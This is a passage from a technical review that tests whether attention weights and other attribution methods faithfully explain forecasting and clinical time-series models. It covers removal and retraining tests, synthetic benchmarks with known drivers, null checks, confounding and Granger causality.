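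SHAPformer's forecasts were only about 1% less accurate than an ordinary transformer's, though it took two to ten times as long to train as the models it was compared with. The removal test is valid for SHAPformer, but it does not test the ordinary transformer, which relied more on the calendar.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed another answer to the problem of impossible inputs in 2019, a procedure called ROAR:

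1. Rank the inputs of every case with the explanation method.
2. Remove the top-ranked fraction from all training and test cases.
3. Train a new model on the reduced data and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare it with a model trained after the same amount of random removal.

The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so gaps are no longer unusual inputs for it. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings in this test.

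But retraining produces a different model, so the test no longer concerns the original one. A model might use only the first of two identical thermometers. Replacing the first thermometer's values would then change the forecasts substantially, and a heat map that highlights this thermometer would be correct. A model retrained without it would use the second thermometer and be just as accurate, so the heat map would fail the test. Retraining measures whether the remaining data can substitute for what was removed, which is useful to know when choosing sensors, but it cannot show what drove an existing forecast. Retraining with uniform attention weights has the same limitation.

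The gaps may also carry information. If the maps highlight night hours for high-risk patients and day hours for the others, a retrained model can predict risk from where the gaps are, without the removed values. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed inputs mattered.

### Three rival methods

**Integrated gradients** moves the input in a straight line from a reference $x^0$ to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way:

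$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores are signed and sum to $F(x) - F(x^0)$. In practice, a sum over a few dozen steps approximates the integral, and each step requires a gradient. The reference $x^0$ plays the same role as a replacement value, and the analyst has to choose it too.

SHAP estimates **Shapley values**, which average an input's effect over subsets of the other inputs. In the example with A, B and C, the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, whereas removing one input at a time gives 0, 0 and 0.20. Shapley values handle duplicates better because some subsets contain neither duplicate. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

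**Learned masks** are explanations found by optimisation. Dynamask, a method for time series, gives each reading a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers until they mark the readings whose removal changes the prediction most. It also penalises masks that vary abruptly over time. Because a learned mask is close to being trained for the removal test, a good score on that test is less impressive than for attention.

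### The clinical benchmark of March 2026

The study by Fan and colleagues, mentioned earlier on self-repair, provides the most favourable recent evidence for attention in clinical time series. They used hospital records from the public MIMIC-IV database to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The datasets have between 137,778 and 220,853 samples, but Fan and colleagues explained only about 1,000 per task because the slower explanation methods could not handle more.

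They trained three models for each task: StageNet, a recurrent model without multi-head attention; StageAttn, which adds a multi-head attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer. They compared six explanation methods and a random baseline, scoring each by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). Gradient-weighted attention requires attention layers, so they could apply it to only six of the nine combinations of model and task.

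| Method | Lost to gradient-weighted attention | Lost to integrated gradients | Beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 6 | – | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would have taken an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP. Gradient-weighted attention did badly only on the transformer's length-of-stay predictions. Fan and colleagues attribute this to poor training, since the transformer was right 24% of the time on that task, while the other two models were right 58 to 59% of the time.

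The speed advantage is convincing. The lead over integrated gradients is less convincing, because a fair coin would land heads at least four times in six throws about a third of the time, and the six combinations are not independent, since they share data and model designs. Counting wins also ignores how large they were. Fan and colleagues do not specify what replaced the removed values, which makes the scores hard to interpret because the choice of replacement can affect them.

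The paper concludes that attention "when leveraged properly" explains predictions faithfully and efficiently. Raw attention weights were not among the six methods tested, so this conclusion applies to weights multiplied by gradients and aggregated over layers, and does not support plotting raw weights as explanations.

Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret, and report that this does not harm accuracy. That is roughly true for predicting death and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057, although a measure that doesn't depend on the decision threshold hardly changed (0.079 and 0.078). All three models predicted this rare condition poorly.

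### Raw attention under three replacement rules

Yeo, Kang and colleagues scored raw attention in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026). They measured comprehensiveness for the top 10 to 50% of the readings and averaged it over tasks and datasets. The data cover the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with over 130 variables. The tasks are predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days.

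Four of their five architectures have scores for attention. One is a transformer that sorts each value into a bin, and another is the same transformer with pretraining on forecasting. STraTS is a transformer that takes in exact values and times, and HyMaTE combines transformer layers with Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent layer. All four read a sequence of measurements, so a reading can simply be left out. The table gives attention's rank among eleven entries (ten versions of explanation methods and a random order), with its score in brackets:

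| Architecture | Reading deleted | Replaced by the variable's median | Replaced by the patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 2nd (0.191) | 4th (0.085) | 5th (0.053) |
| Binned transformer, pretrained | joint 3rd (0.068) | joint 8th (0.033) | 8th (0.019) |
| HyMaTE | 1st (0.143) | 5th (0.082) | 4th (0.051) |
| STraTS | 8th (0.038) | 9th, below random (0.019) | joint 8th (0.016) |

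Attention's faithfulness varies even within this one study. On HyMaTE, attention beat every other method when readings were removed. On STraTS with medians, a random order did slightly better (0.025). Some neighbouring ranks are too close to separate. On HyMaTE with nearest values, for example, attention scored 0.051 and integrated gradients 0.049, each with a standard deviation of 0.003. These deviations come from resampling cases and don't include differences between training runs.

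Attention ranked higher under deletion than under the other rules for all the architectures except STraTS, where it ranked near the bottom under every rule. This is probably because deletion also removes the fact that someone took the measurement. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the test's existence is informative whatever the result. Replacing the result with a median or a nearby value keeps that information. The weights may therefore often mark measurements that matter to the model more for their presence than for their values.

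A test can favour a method that shares its assumptions. Yeo and colleagues used each variable's median as the reference for integrated gradients. The method came first on three of the five architectures when the test also replaced inputs with the median, but on none under the other two replacement rules.

The result for STraTS may be due to its architecture. Each layer averages its input with its output, and Yeo and colleagues argue that this makes the hidden states increasingly alike. They use this to explain why their own method failed on STraTS, but similar hidden states would also weaken attention weights as explanations.

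The STraTS results also show that judging heat maps by eye can be misleading. Yeo and colleagues compared the maps with a standard score of how badly each organ is failing. For readmission in MIMIC-III, attention separated severe from normal readings better than any other method, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a severe reading above a normal one) of 0.627. Yet the attention map was almost unrelated to what moved the prediction, with a comprehensiveness of 0.008 under the nearest-value rule, against 0.006 for a random order and 0.057 for integrated gradients.

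In the pretrained transformer, attention did better than random selection on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. For deaths in MIMIC-III, average comprehensiveness was 0.036 for attention and 0.003 for random selection. But when the model kept only the top tenth of the readings, the prediction changed by 0.250, compared with 0.051 for a random tenth. The highlighted readings affected the prediction, but on their own they gave a badly distorted picture of the patient.

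Yeo and colleagues' own method, which groups readings into recurring clinical patterns, ranked first on four of the five architectures under the nearest-value rule. It is trained partly to select patterns whose removal weakens the prediction, which is close to what the test measures.

Neither of the two clinical studies compared raw attention with gradient-weighted attention, which is the comparison that matters most here. Fan and colleagues scored only the gradient-weighted version, and Yeo and colleagues scored only the raw one. Both studies also scored integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention beat it in four of six combinations, and raw attention beat it in four of twelve, with three of those four under deletion. This suggests that the gradients help, but the studies differ in their models, references and removal rules.

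### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

A resemblance between a heat map of attention and one from integrated gradients does not confirm the attention map, because two methods can agree by missing the same thing. For example, gradients and single removals can both miss the importance of two interchangeable readings.

Two methods may also agree because they are nearly the same. Yeo and colleagues ran integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, a close relative, and on many tasks the two methods' scores were identical to two or three decimal places. Agreement between them is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

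Hertel and colleagues applied two SHAP estimators to the same transformer, one that altered input values independently and one that altered them in groups. On the German load data, the two estimators gave similar importances. On artificial data with calculated reference importances, both were inaccurate for the inputs that mattered most, including past load and the hour of the day. This doesn't prove that the estimators misdescribed the model, because the references describe the process that generated the data, and the transformer may have learned something else. But it does show that agreement between the two estimators doesn't guarantee that they found the real dependencies.

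When two maps disagree, removing the readings that only one of them highlights is more informative than correlating the maps.

### Flaws in the scores

Some faithfulness metrics favor explanations that highlight more words. Earlier work introduced "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove or keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score, to avoid abruptly deleting whole passages. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that methods with higher average importance scores therefore keep more words. On IMDb reviews, random importance scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores then beat six of seven real attribution methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.052 for attention.

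The proposed correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.47 to 0.28 without changing the order. Repeating the test for shares from 5 to 95% gives a curve, and the area under it is the final score.

After the correction, raw attention from the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat random scores on sufficiency, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 over five datasets (higher is better in this version). On comprehensiveness, its average was slightly worse than random, at 0.768 against 0.779. Excluding one question-answering dataset with unusually large values reverses the comprehensiveness result, and attention then leads by 0.567 to 0.502.

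Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations instead check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. A method can pass this check without any insight into the model. Integrated gradients passes by design, but if the difference were 30 megawatts, a method that attributed all of it to a randomly chosen pump signal would also pass.

Comprehensiveness scores can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with a wrapper around the model that detects inputs with missing words, which look unlike ordinary text, and changes the output only for those inputs. Accuracy on real inputs stays the same. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 without making the attention map more faithful, while the F1 score stayed at 58.2.

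A model that behaves erratically when readings are missing can produce the same inflation without anyone intending it. The random baseline offers some protection. With the wrapper, random highlighting scored 0.65 on the same dataset, so attention's 0.61 is no evidence of faithfulness. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats removal scores for medical images as complementary evidence that depends on the replacement value, the regions and the order of removal. For a heat map of a forecast, this means fixing those choices before seeing the scores and repeating the test with at least one other replacement rule.

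## Testing on data whose true drivers are known

Removing or altering inputs shows how a model responds, but with real data nobody knows for certain which variables and lags drive the target. With artificial data, the researcher chooses them and can then check whether the model's attention weights point to those inputs, and whether they still do after retraining.

### Building the test

The test starts from an equation for the target. In the electricity example, let demand depend on the temperature five hours earlier and the wind speed two hours earlier:

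$$y_t = 0.8\,T_{t-5} + 0.6\,W_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

A price series is also among the inputs but plays no role. All three inputs are independent random values with variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The procedure is then:

1. Generate a long series and divide it into consecutive stretches for training, validation and testing. Cut the windows only afterwards, so that no window spans two stretches.
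2. Choose a window that covers the longest lag, which is five hours here.
3. Train the model several times on the same data with different random seeds.
4. Aggregate the weights of each run by a rule fixed in advance. Temperature and wind should rank above price, and their correct lags above the others.
5. Report the mean and the spread over runs.

The comparison should use the order of the weights, not their exact sizes. The two coefficients' shares of their total are 0.57 and 0.43, but a model can use both inputs correctly with other weights, because its value vectors may differ in length. Attention weights also can't be negative, so none can match a negative coefficient.

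With artificial data, we also know the lowest error any model can reach. Here it is a mean squared error of 0.25, the variance of the noise. A model that ignores temperature can't get below 0.89, and one that ignores wind can't get below 0.61, so a model with an error of 0.26 must be using both.

This argument only works if the inputs have no substitutes. If neighbouring hours' temperatures had a correlation of 0.95, a model that used lag 4 instead of lag 5 would still reach an error of 0.31. *TempShap* (2026), which tests attributions for forecasts, avoids this problem by drawing new values independently at every time step, so only the planted lag holds the information. However, its variables come in two correlated blocks, with one planted driver in each. Attributions for single cells peaked at the right lags, but a method that scores groups of inputs could not separate the variables.

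Barić and Horvatić (2025), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, train a model five times and keep a coefficient only if its mean is more than 1.95 standard deviations from zero. Attention weights need a different reference point because they are always positive. With five variables, an even split gives each a weight of 0.20. A weight of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is 4.4 standard deviations from zero but only 0.4 from the even split.

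### Four attention models on ten datasets

The 2021 benchmark by Barić and colleagues is the main direct test of attention weights in forecasting. Each dataset has 20,000 time steps, and the last 2,000 are test data. The window is ten steps long and all the true lags are shorter than that, so a wrong answer can't be due to missing information.

The datasets become gradually more complicated. The simplest consists of constants plus noise. In dataset 2, five series each depend only on their own past:

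$$x_t = \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-7} + \varepsilon_t$$

In dataset 4, two series generate each other, with coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 at lags 2, 5 and 9, and neither depends on its own past. In dataset 5, one series drives all five. Datasets 3 and 6 are nonlinear versions of datasets 2 and 5. Dataset 7 mixes positive and negative effects, and dataset 8 switches between two rules. The last two come from physics and mathematics. One is a grid of 100 magnetic spins that interact with their neighbours, and the other is the logistic map, a short equation that can produce chaos.

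Barić and colleagues tested DA-RNN, IMV-LSTM, seq2graph and TCDF. Seq2graph uses recurrent networks with one set of attention weights over time steps and another over variables. TCDF uses convolutions and learns one attention weight per input series, then compares that weight with a threshold to identify drivers.

| Model | Training runs | Variables | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2graph | 5 | near even on dataset 2; favours the first series on dataset 4 | favours the beginning of the window |
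| TCDF | 10 | right on dataset 2 when it finds a driver; wrong on dataset 4 | usually finds one lag, almost always the wrong one |
| DA-RNN | 3 | near even on dataset 5, where one series drives everything | favours the end of the window |
| IMV-LSTM | 3 | right on most datasets; wrong for two series on dataset 8 | favours the end of the window |

On dataset 2, Seq2graph's variable weights are nearly even, between 0.18 and 0.22, as described earlier. TCDF fails differently. On dataset 4, it identified a single series as the driver of both series, choosing the first in 70% of runs and the second in 30%. A single training run would therefore give a clear answer that is wrong for one of the two series, and the next run might give the opposite answer. On dataset 2, TCDF never identified a wrong driver, but it found a driver for the last series in only 10% of runs.

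IMV-LSTM did best. It identified each series' own past as the driver on dataset 2 and the other series as the driver on dataset 4. Its results varied little between runs on dataset 2 and more on dataset 4. On dataset 8, the second and third series copy either the first or the fourth, depending on the first series' value five steps earlier. But IMV-LSTM gave most of the weight to the copying series' own past, and TCDF made almost the same mistake.

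None of the three recurrent models reliably found the right lags. Barić and colleagues suspect the recurrent layers are the cause. This is plausible because a hidden state at the end of the window can already contain the readings from lags 3 and 7.

These failures were hard to detect from the forecasts. On dataset 4, seq2graph's variable weights were wrong, but its mean squared error was 0.00032, not far from IMV-LSTM's 0.00024. On dataset 8, it even had the lowest average error of the four models, 0.18 compared with 0.26 for IMV-LSTM.

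An earlier test gave a similar result. In *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model*, Guo and Lin (2018) introduced a forerunner of IMV-LSTM and tested it on a generated target that depended on its own past and on two of ten other series. Their model gave the two drivers the highest importance, 0.18 each, but gave an irrelevant series 0.17. DA-RNN ranked three irrelevant series first, with 0.11 to 0.12, and one driver fourth, with 0.10, though its forecasting error was only 4% higher than their model's. Guo and Lin's model ranked the drivers correctly, but the gap of 0.01 was too small for anyone to tell from the weights alone which series were drivers.

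### Finding the time step but not the variable

Other attribution methods have this kind of problem too. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, on recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers. They did not test raw attention weights. Their artificial inputs had 50 variables and 50 time steps. They marked the informative cells, usually a rectangular block, by adding a constant in one class and subtracting it in the other.

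Ismail and colleagues report results from models with over 95% accuracy. The methods often found the informative time steps, but highlighted nearly all the variables at those steps, informative or not. When they gave the same data as a picture to a convolutional image classifier, the maps distinguished the variables much better. They conclude that the methods do not properly separate the time and variable dimensions, but do not establish the exact mechanism.

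Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and variables separately:

1. Compute an attribution map for the original input.
2. Mask all the variables at one time step, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The sum is that step's time relevance. Repeat this for every step.
3. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes in the same way to get its variable relevance.
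4. Multiply the two relevances to get the score of each cell.

If a step has a time relevance of 10 and two of its variables have relevances of 4 and 1, those variables score 40 and 10. If ten of 50 steps pass the threshold, the method needs 550 maps besides the original.

For a convolutional model, rescaling plain gradients raised the area under their precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was in a fixed place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that are highlighted. Even the improved scores are well below 1, which a perfect map would score. *WinTSR* (2024) proposes a windowed version of the rescaling and tests it on newer models.

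For a model with separate time and variable weights, this means checking each set against the known drivers separately. A combined score can look acceptable because the time weights are right, even when the variable weights are no better than chance.

Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods whose top-ranked cells reduced the model's performance most when removed often had the lowest precision and recall against the known truth. Invalid replacement values can't explain this, because the researchers drew the replacements from the known process that had generated the data. A model may not need all the informative cells. If twenty cells carry the same signal and the model uses three of them, a map of those three is faithful but has a recall of 15%.

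### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks make it easier to test explanations on data whose true drivers are known, and the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) supports such tests. But the benchmarks' results for attention are less informative than one might hope.

Delibasoglu and Heintz generated eight datasets to compare CrossScaleNet with other models. In one, lags 1 to 15 of two variables matter, and in another only lags 71 to 77 do. They judged the attention maps by eye and found that the Temporal Fusion Transformer did poorly on two datasets, while PatchTST's maps were roughly right. But PatchTST forecasts the target only from the target's own history, so a map can evidently resemble the true lags even when the model has no access to the variables that generated the target.

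*TimeSliver* (2026) evaluates attributions over time in classification by the area under the precision–recall curve. A method it calls attention tracing scored 0.35, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.08 on four artificial datasets. A random ranking scores roughly the share of time points that matter, so 0.35 would be no better than chance if a third of the points mattered, but quite good if only one in twenty did.

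In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the product of time weight and variable weight in a simplified Temporal Fusion Transformer. They used real data, whose true drivers were unknown, so they measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, keeping only the 14% or so of inputs with the highest products moved the forecast 2.28 times as far from the original as hiding all the inputs did. On weather data the ratio was 0.23, so the top-ranked inputs largely preserved the forecast. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues were promoting a competing model, but the transformer result is too poor to explain easily by the choice of comparison alone. Unlike tests on artificial datasets, this test shows whether the map describes the model, not whether the model found the true drivers.

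### A wrong model or an unfaithful explanation

Attention weights may not match the true drivers for two reasons. The model may use the true drivers but assign high weights to other inputs, which makes the weights unfaithful. Or the model may have learned to forecast from other inputs, and the weights may correctly reflect this.

Suppose temperature gets almost no weight in the electricity example. One can find out why by checking the trained model's error on the test data, then raising the temperature at lag 5 by 1 and rerunning the model:

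| Mean squared error | Effect of raising temperature by 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | forecast stays the same | the model missed a driver, and the low weight is faithful |
| 0.26 | forecast rises by about 0.8 | the model found the driver, and the low weight is unfaithful |

Most benchmarks do not alter a trained model's inputs to check which ones it uses, and they treat every mismatch with the true drivers as an error in the explanation. Barić and colleagues did not alter their models' inputs either, so their results show that one can't identify the true drivers from the weights, but not that the weights are wrong about which inputs the models use.

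Barić and Horvatić later tested a network without attention on corrected versions of the same datasets. It produces a signed coefficient for every variable and lag, multiplies each reading by its coefficient, and adds the results and a constant to get the forecast. For one of the series in dataset 2, it estimated the two true coefficients, both 0.5, as 0.499 and 0.501. Its mean squared error on that dataset was 0.00076, compared with 0.0018 for IMV-LSTM. The data therefore contained enough information to find lags 3 and 7, and IMV-LSTM had probably not made full use of those lags. Some of the error in its time weights may come from the model itself rather than from using the weights as an explanation.

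On dataset 8 the gap was tenfold (0.026 against 0.26), but this comparison is less reliable because Barić and Horvatić changed how the dataset is generated yet report exactly the same error for IMV-LSTM as in 2021.

**When shortcuts stop working.** The logistic map shows why a model may have no reason to learn the true drivers. In dataset 10, the first series follows

$$x_t = r\,x_{t-3}\,(1 - x_{t-3})$$

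The second series follows the same rule with a lag of 5, and the third is the average of the first at lag 3 and the second at lag 5. The constant $r$ determines how complicated the behaviour is.

With $r = 1.5$, all three series settle at one third, so any set of weights gives a perfect forecast, and IMV-LSTM's variable weights were completely wrong. With $r = 3.55$, the weights were much closer to the true ones, and with $r = 3.56996$, where chaos begins, they were almost right for the first two series. Barić and colleagues suggest that a model learns the true process only when the data are hard enough to require it.

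The arithmetic supports this explanation. With $r = 3.2$, the rule alternates between two values, so the first series repeats at least every six steps and the second at least every ten. Both repeats fit in the ten-step window, so a model can forecast perfectly by copying an old value. With $r = 3.55$, the rule runs through eight values and the first series usually repeats only every 24 steps. Copying from within the window no longer works at this setting, and the weights also improved there.

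The spins behaved similarly. At a low temperature they rarely flip, so predicting that each spin will keep its last state is usually correct, and IMV-LSTM's map of influences was blurred. At a higher temperature, the map correctly highlighted the neighbouring spins.

The weights for the third logistic series were still wrong at the onset of chaos, although IMV-LSTM's average error on the dataset was only 0.00009. The model may have found another shortcut, since the series are still close to periodic at that point, or its weights may be unfaithful. Only changing the trained model's inputs would show which explanation is right.

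In real data, calm periods are therefore a poor basis for judging which variables a model has learned to use. If demand barely changes from day to day, yesterday's value is enough for a good forecast, and the weight on temperature shows little about how the model would handle a heatwave.

### Null checks

A model can also behave differently on real data than on artificial data, even if it did well in the benchmark. Null checks are useful here because they don't require known drivers. The researcher adds or removes something that should have a predictable effect on a faithful heat map, then checks whether the effect appears. Ismail and colleagues used randomly assigned scores as a control, and cite work by Adebayo and colleagues that randomised a model's parameters or its training labels.

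| Check | What to do | Result to expect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | replace the trained parameters with random ones, without retraining | the pattern disappears or changes with every draw | the same lags or variables still stand out |
| Shuffled targets | give each training window another window's target and retrain | no skill on new data, and no preference that recurs across seeds | the original pattern returns |
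| Added noise variable | add a series unrelated to the target and retrain | less weight than the real drivers in every run | it outranks a supposed driver |
| Duplicated variable | add an exact copy of an input and retrain | the copies' total stays near the original weight, however they divide it | the total rises clearly |

Randomising the parameters is the check that needs the least computation. It would help show whether the recurrent models concentrate attention on the ends of the window because of their architecture or their training. It would also reveal rollout's bias towards old steps in masked transformers.

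Attention weights may be uneven even when a model is trained on shuffled targets. The weights must sum to one, so a single run may well put 0.5 on temperature. If five out of five runs do so, the preference does not come from forecasting demand, and the same weight in the real model is not evidence that temperature matters. Training should stop when the validation error stops improving, because a large model can otherwise memorise the shuffled pairs.

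The noise variable should be as smooth as the real inputs. The shuffled series that Qin and colleagues added to their stock data jump around from minute to minute, so they are easy to tell apart from prices. Another year's temperatures would be too informative, because they still follow the seasons and the time of day. An artificial series with the same typical size and smoothness as temperature, but no link to the calendar, is a fairer control. Its weight then provides a threshold for the real inputs. If the control's weight ranges from 0.06 to 0.11 over five runs and price gets 0.10, the weights provide no evidence that the model uses price.

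Duplicating a variable tests whether its apparent importance depends on how many columns it has. Suppose temperature, wind and price have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second temperature column gets the same score as the first. The softmax then gives 0.33 to each temperature column, 0.20 to wind and 0.13 to price. Temperature's total has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, although the model has received no new information. Retraining can correct this by lowering both temperature scores by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which restores the total to 0.5. If the total stays near 0.67 after retraining, the weights partly reflect the number of columns, and a group of ten related sensors will look more important than a single sensor that carries the same information.

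## From influence on a prediction to causes in the world

Weight erasure and input removal show what a trained model relies on, but not what would happen in the world if someone changed that input, because a model can forecast well from a variable that merely correlates with the cause.

### A useful input with no effect on the outcome

Suppose an electricity company has hourly records of demand and of visitors to the city's outdoor pool, but no temperature records. Heat fills the pool about an hour later. Buildings warm up more slowly, so air conditioning raises demand only after three hours. Let $H_t$ be the heat, $P_t$ the visitors in hundreds and $Y_t$ the demand in megawatts, all as deviations from the usual value for that hour:

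$$P_t = H_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad Y_t = 20\,H_{t-3} + \varepsilon_t$$

The heat is independent from hour to hour and has variance 1. The two noise terms have variances of 0.25 and 100. Visitors do not appear in the equation for demand, so they have no effect on it.

Visitor numbers from two hours ago reflect the heat that is driving demand now. The best linear forecast from the company's records is therefore $16\,P_{t-2}$, with a mean squared error of 180, compared with 500 for always predicting the usual demand. A good attention model would give most of its weight to pool visitors at lag 2, and that weight could pass every test of influence. Shuffling the visitor numbers raises the error from 180 to 820, and adding 100 visitors raises the forecast by 16 megawatts. But if the city closes the pool, keeping 200 visitors away, the forecast falls by 32 megawatts while demand stays the same.

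Heat is a confounder here because it causes both the input and the outcome, and the visitor count is a proxy for it. If the company starts recording temperature, the best forecast becomes $20\,H_{t-3}$ and the visitor count adds nothing. The weight on the pool therefore depends on what else the company records, although the pool's effect on demand is zero in both cases.

Medical records contain similar proxies. In Li and Padman's kidney disease data, health care spending ranks among the top predictors of kidney failure, both in their own model and in RETAIN. Their model passed its deletion tests, but spending probably reflects how ill a patient already is, and cutting it would not protect patients' kidneys.

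### Expectations, treatments and measurement times

A later outcome cannot cause an earlier reading, but someone's expectation of that outcome can. For example, a grid operator who expects a peak in demand starts a standby power station in advance. The start signal predicts the peak very well, so a forecasting model should give it a large weight. But starting the station on a quiet day would not raise demand.

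Doctors also act on what they expect. Li and Padman describe how a sudden drop in blood pressure can lead to treatment with a vasopressor, a drug that raises it, which in turn affects heart rate and organ function. Because the sickest patients are the most likely to get such a drug, it can predict death even if it saves lives. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
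|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often overall. If the records don't capture severity, a model should predict a higher risk for treated patients. Anyone who took a large weight on the drug as a sign of danger would be wrong.

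The timing of measurements can be informative too. Li and Padman's intensive care model receives indicators of missing values and the time since each variable's last measurement. As with the lactate test, a short gap can predict a bad outcome, but ordering another test does not make the patient sicker. If the hospital began testing everyone every six hours, the gaps would no longer distinguish the worrying cases, and the model's forecasts could get worse even though the patients had not changed. This matters especially for *CVTA*, whose attention weights depend on measurement times.

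### Granger causality

Granger causality compares two forecasts of a series $y$. The first uses the past of $y$ and of all the other recorded series except $x$. The second also uses the past of $x$. If the second forecast is better, $x$ Granger-causes $y$. In the usual linear version, with $z$ standing for the other series, the second forecast comes from

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} c_i\,z_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\,x_{t-i} + e_t$$

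and the first sets every $b_i$ to zero. A statistical test then checks whether the error falls by more than one would expect by chance.

In the pool example, forecasting demand from its own past gives an error of 500, and adding pool visitors reduces it to 180, so the visitors Granger-cause demand. When temperature is also included, the forecast without visitors already has an error of 100, the variance of the noise, and adding visitors no longer helps. The test gives the right causal answer once the company records temperature, the confounder.

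A causal interpretation therefore assumes that the data include every common cause, that the effect takes at least one time step to appear, that the chosen lags are long enough, and that the relationship stays stable over time. Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, list unmeasured series and the restriction to linear dependence among the limits of Granger causality. The method can also miss real causes. If two columns hold the same temperature readings, neither improves a forecast that already uses the other, so neither Granger-causes demand.

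### Attention weights that agree with Granger tests

Two papers on the multi-variable LSTM, the forerunner of IMV-LSTM, report that its attention agrees with Granger tests. In *An Interpretable LSTM Neural Network for Autoregressive Exogenous Model*, Guo, Lin and Lu (2018) forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing from seven weather variables. Three of the four variables with the highest average attention weights (dew point, pressure and temperature) also passed a Granger test. In a longer paper, Guo and Lin used importance scores that take each variable's forecasting accuracy into account. The top three variables (dew point, wind speed and pressure) all passed the Granger test.

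If the test selects three of the seven variables, a random ranking would put all three in the top four places 11% of the time and in the top three places 3% of the time. Finding them in the top three is therefore better evidence of agreement than finding them in the top four.

But the reference list changed between the two papers. Temperature passed the test in the first paper, but wind speed replaces it in the second. The second paper does not explain the change, though it did check whether each series needed differencing (replacing values by their changes), which can alter the result of a Granger test. The choice of list matters a great deal for the comparison. The second paper criticises DA-RNN for missing some of the variables, but DA-RNN ranked temperature, dew point and pressure highest, the same three variables that counted as a success in the first paper.

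Even perfect agreement between the model and the Granger test would show only that the same variables are useful for forecasting in both. With either method, a proxy can look like a cause. The first paper attributes the importance of dew point and pressure to the arrival of the northerly wind, which affects both and brings drier, fresher air. If so, the wind is a common cause of the weather readings and the cleaner air, like the heat in the pool example.

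### Thresholding attention and permuting the candidates

TCDF, one of the models in the benchmark by Barić and colleagues, uses attention only to select candidate causes. Nauta and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. Train a separate convolutional network to forecast each series from all the series. Each input series has one learned attention score, which is the same for every time step.
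2. Sort the scores and look for the largest gap between neighbours, subject to a few rules that keep at least two candidates. The series above the gap are potential causes.
3. Randomly permute one candidate's values over time and run the trained network again, without retraining.
4. Accept the candidate as a cause if the permutation destroys at least a fifth of the improvement that training had achieved.
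5. Read the delay between cause and effect from the largest convolution weights.

If $L_1$ is the loss after the first round of training, $L$ the final loss and $L_{\text{perm}}$ the loss after permuting, the condition in step 4 is

$$L_1 - L_{\text{perm}} \le 0.8\,(L_1 - L)$$

On nine simulated financial datasets, the permutation step raised the F1 score for finding the true causal links from 0.22 to 0.64. On 27 simulated brain-imaging datasets, F1 was 0.60 with or without it. Nauta and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the many common causes in the financial data. Two stock portfolios that depend on the same factor can predict each other, so attention may select one as a cause of the other. If the factor is among the inputs, the network can still use it when the selected portfolio is permuted, so the loss hardly rises.

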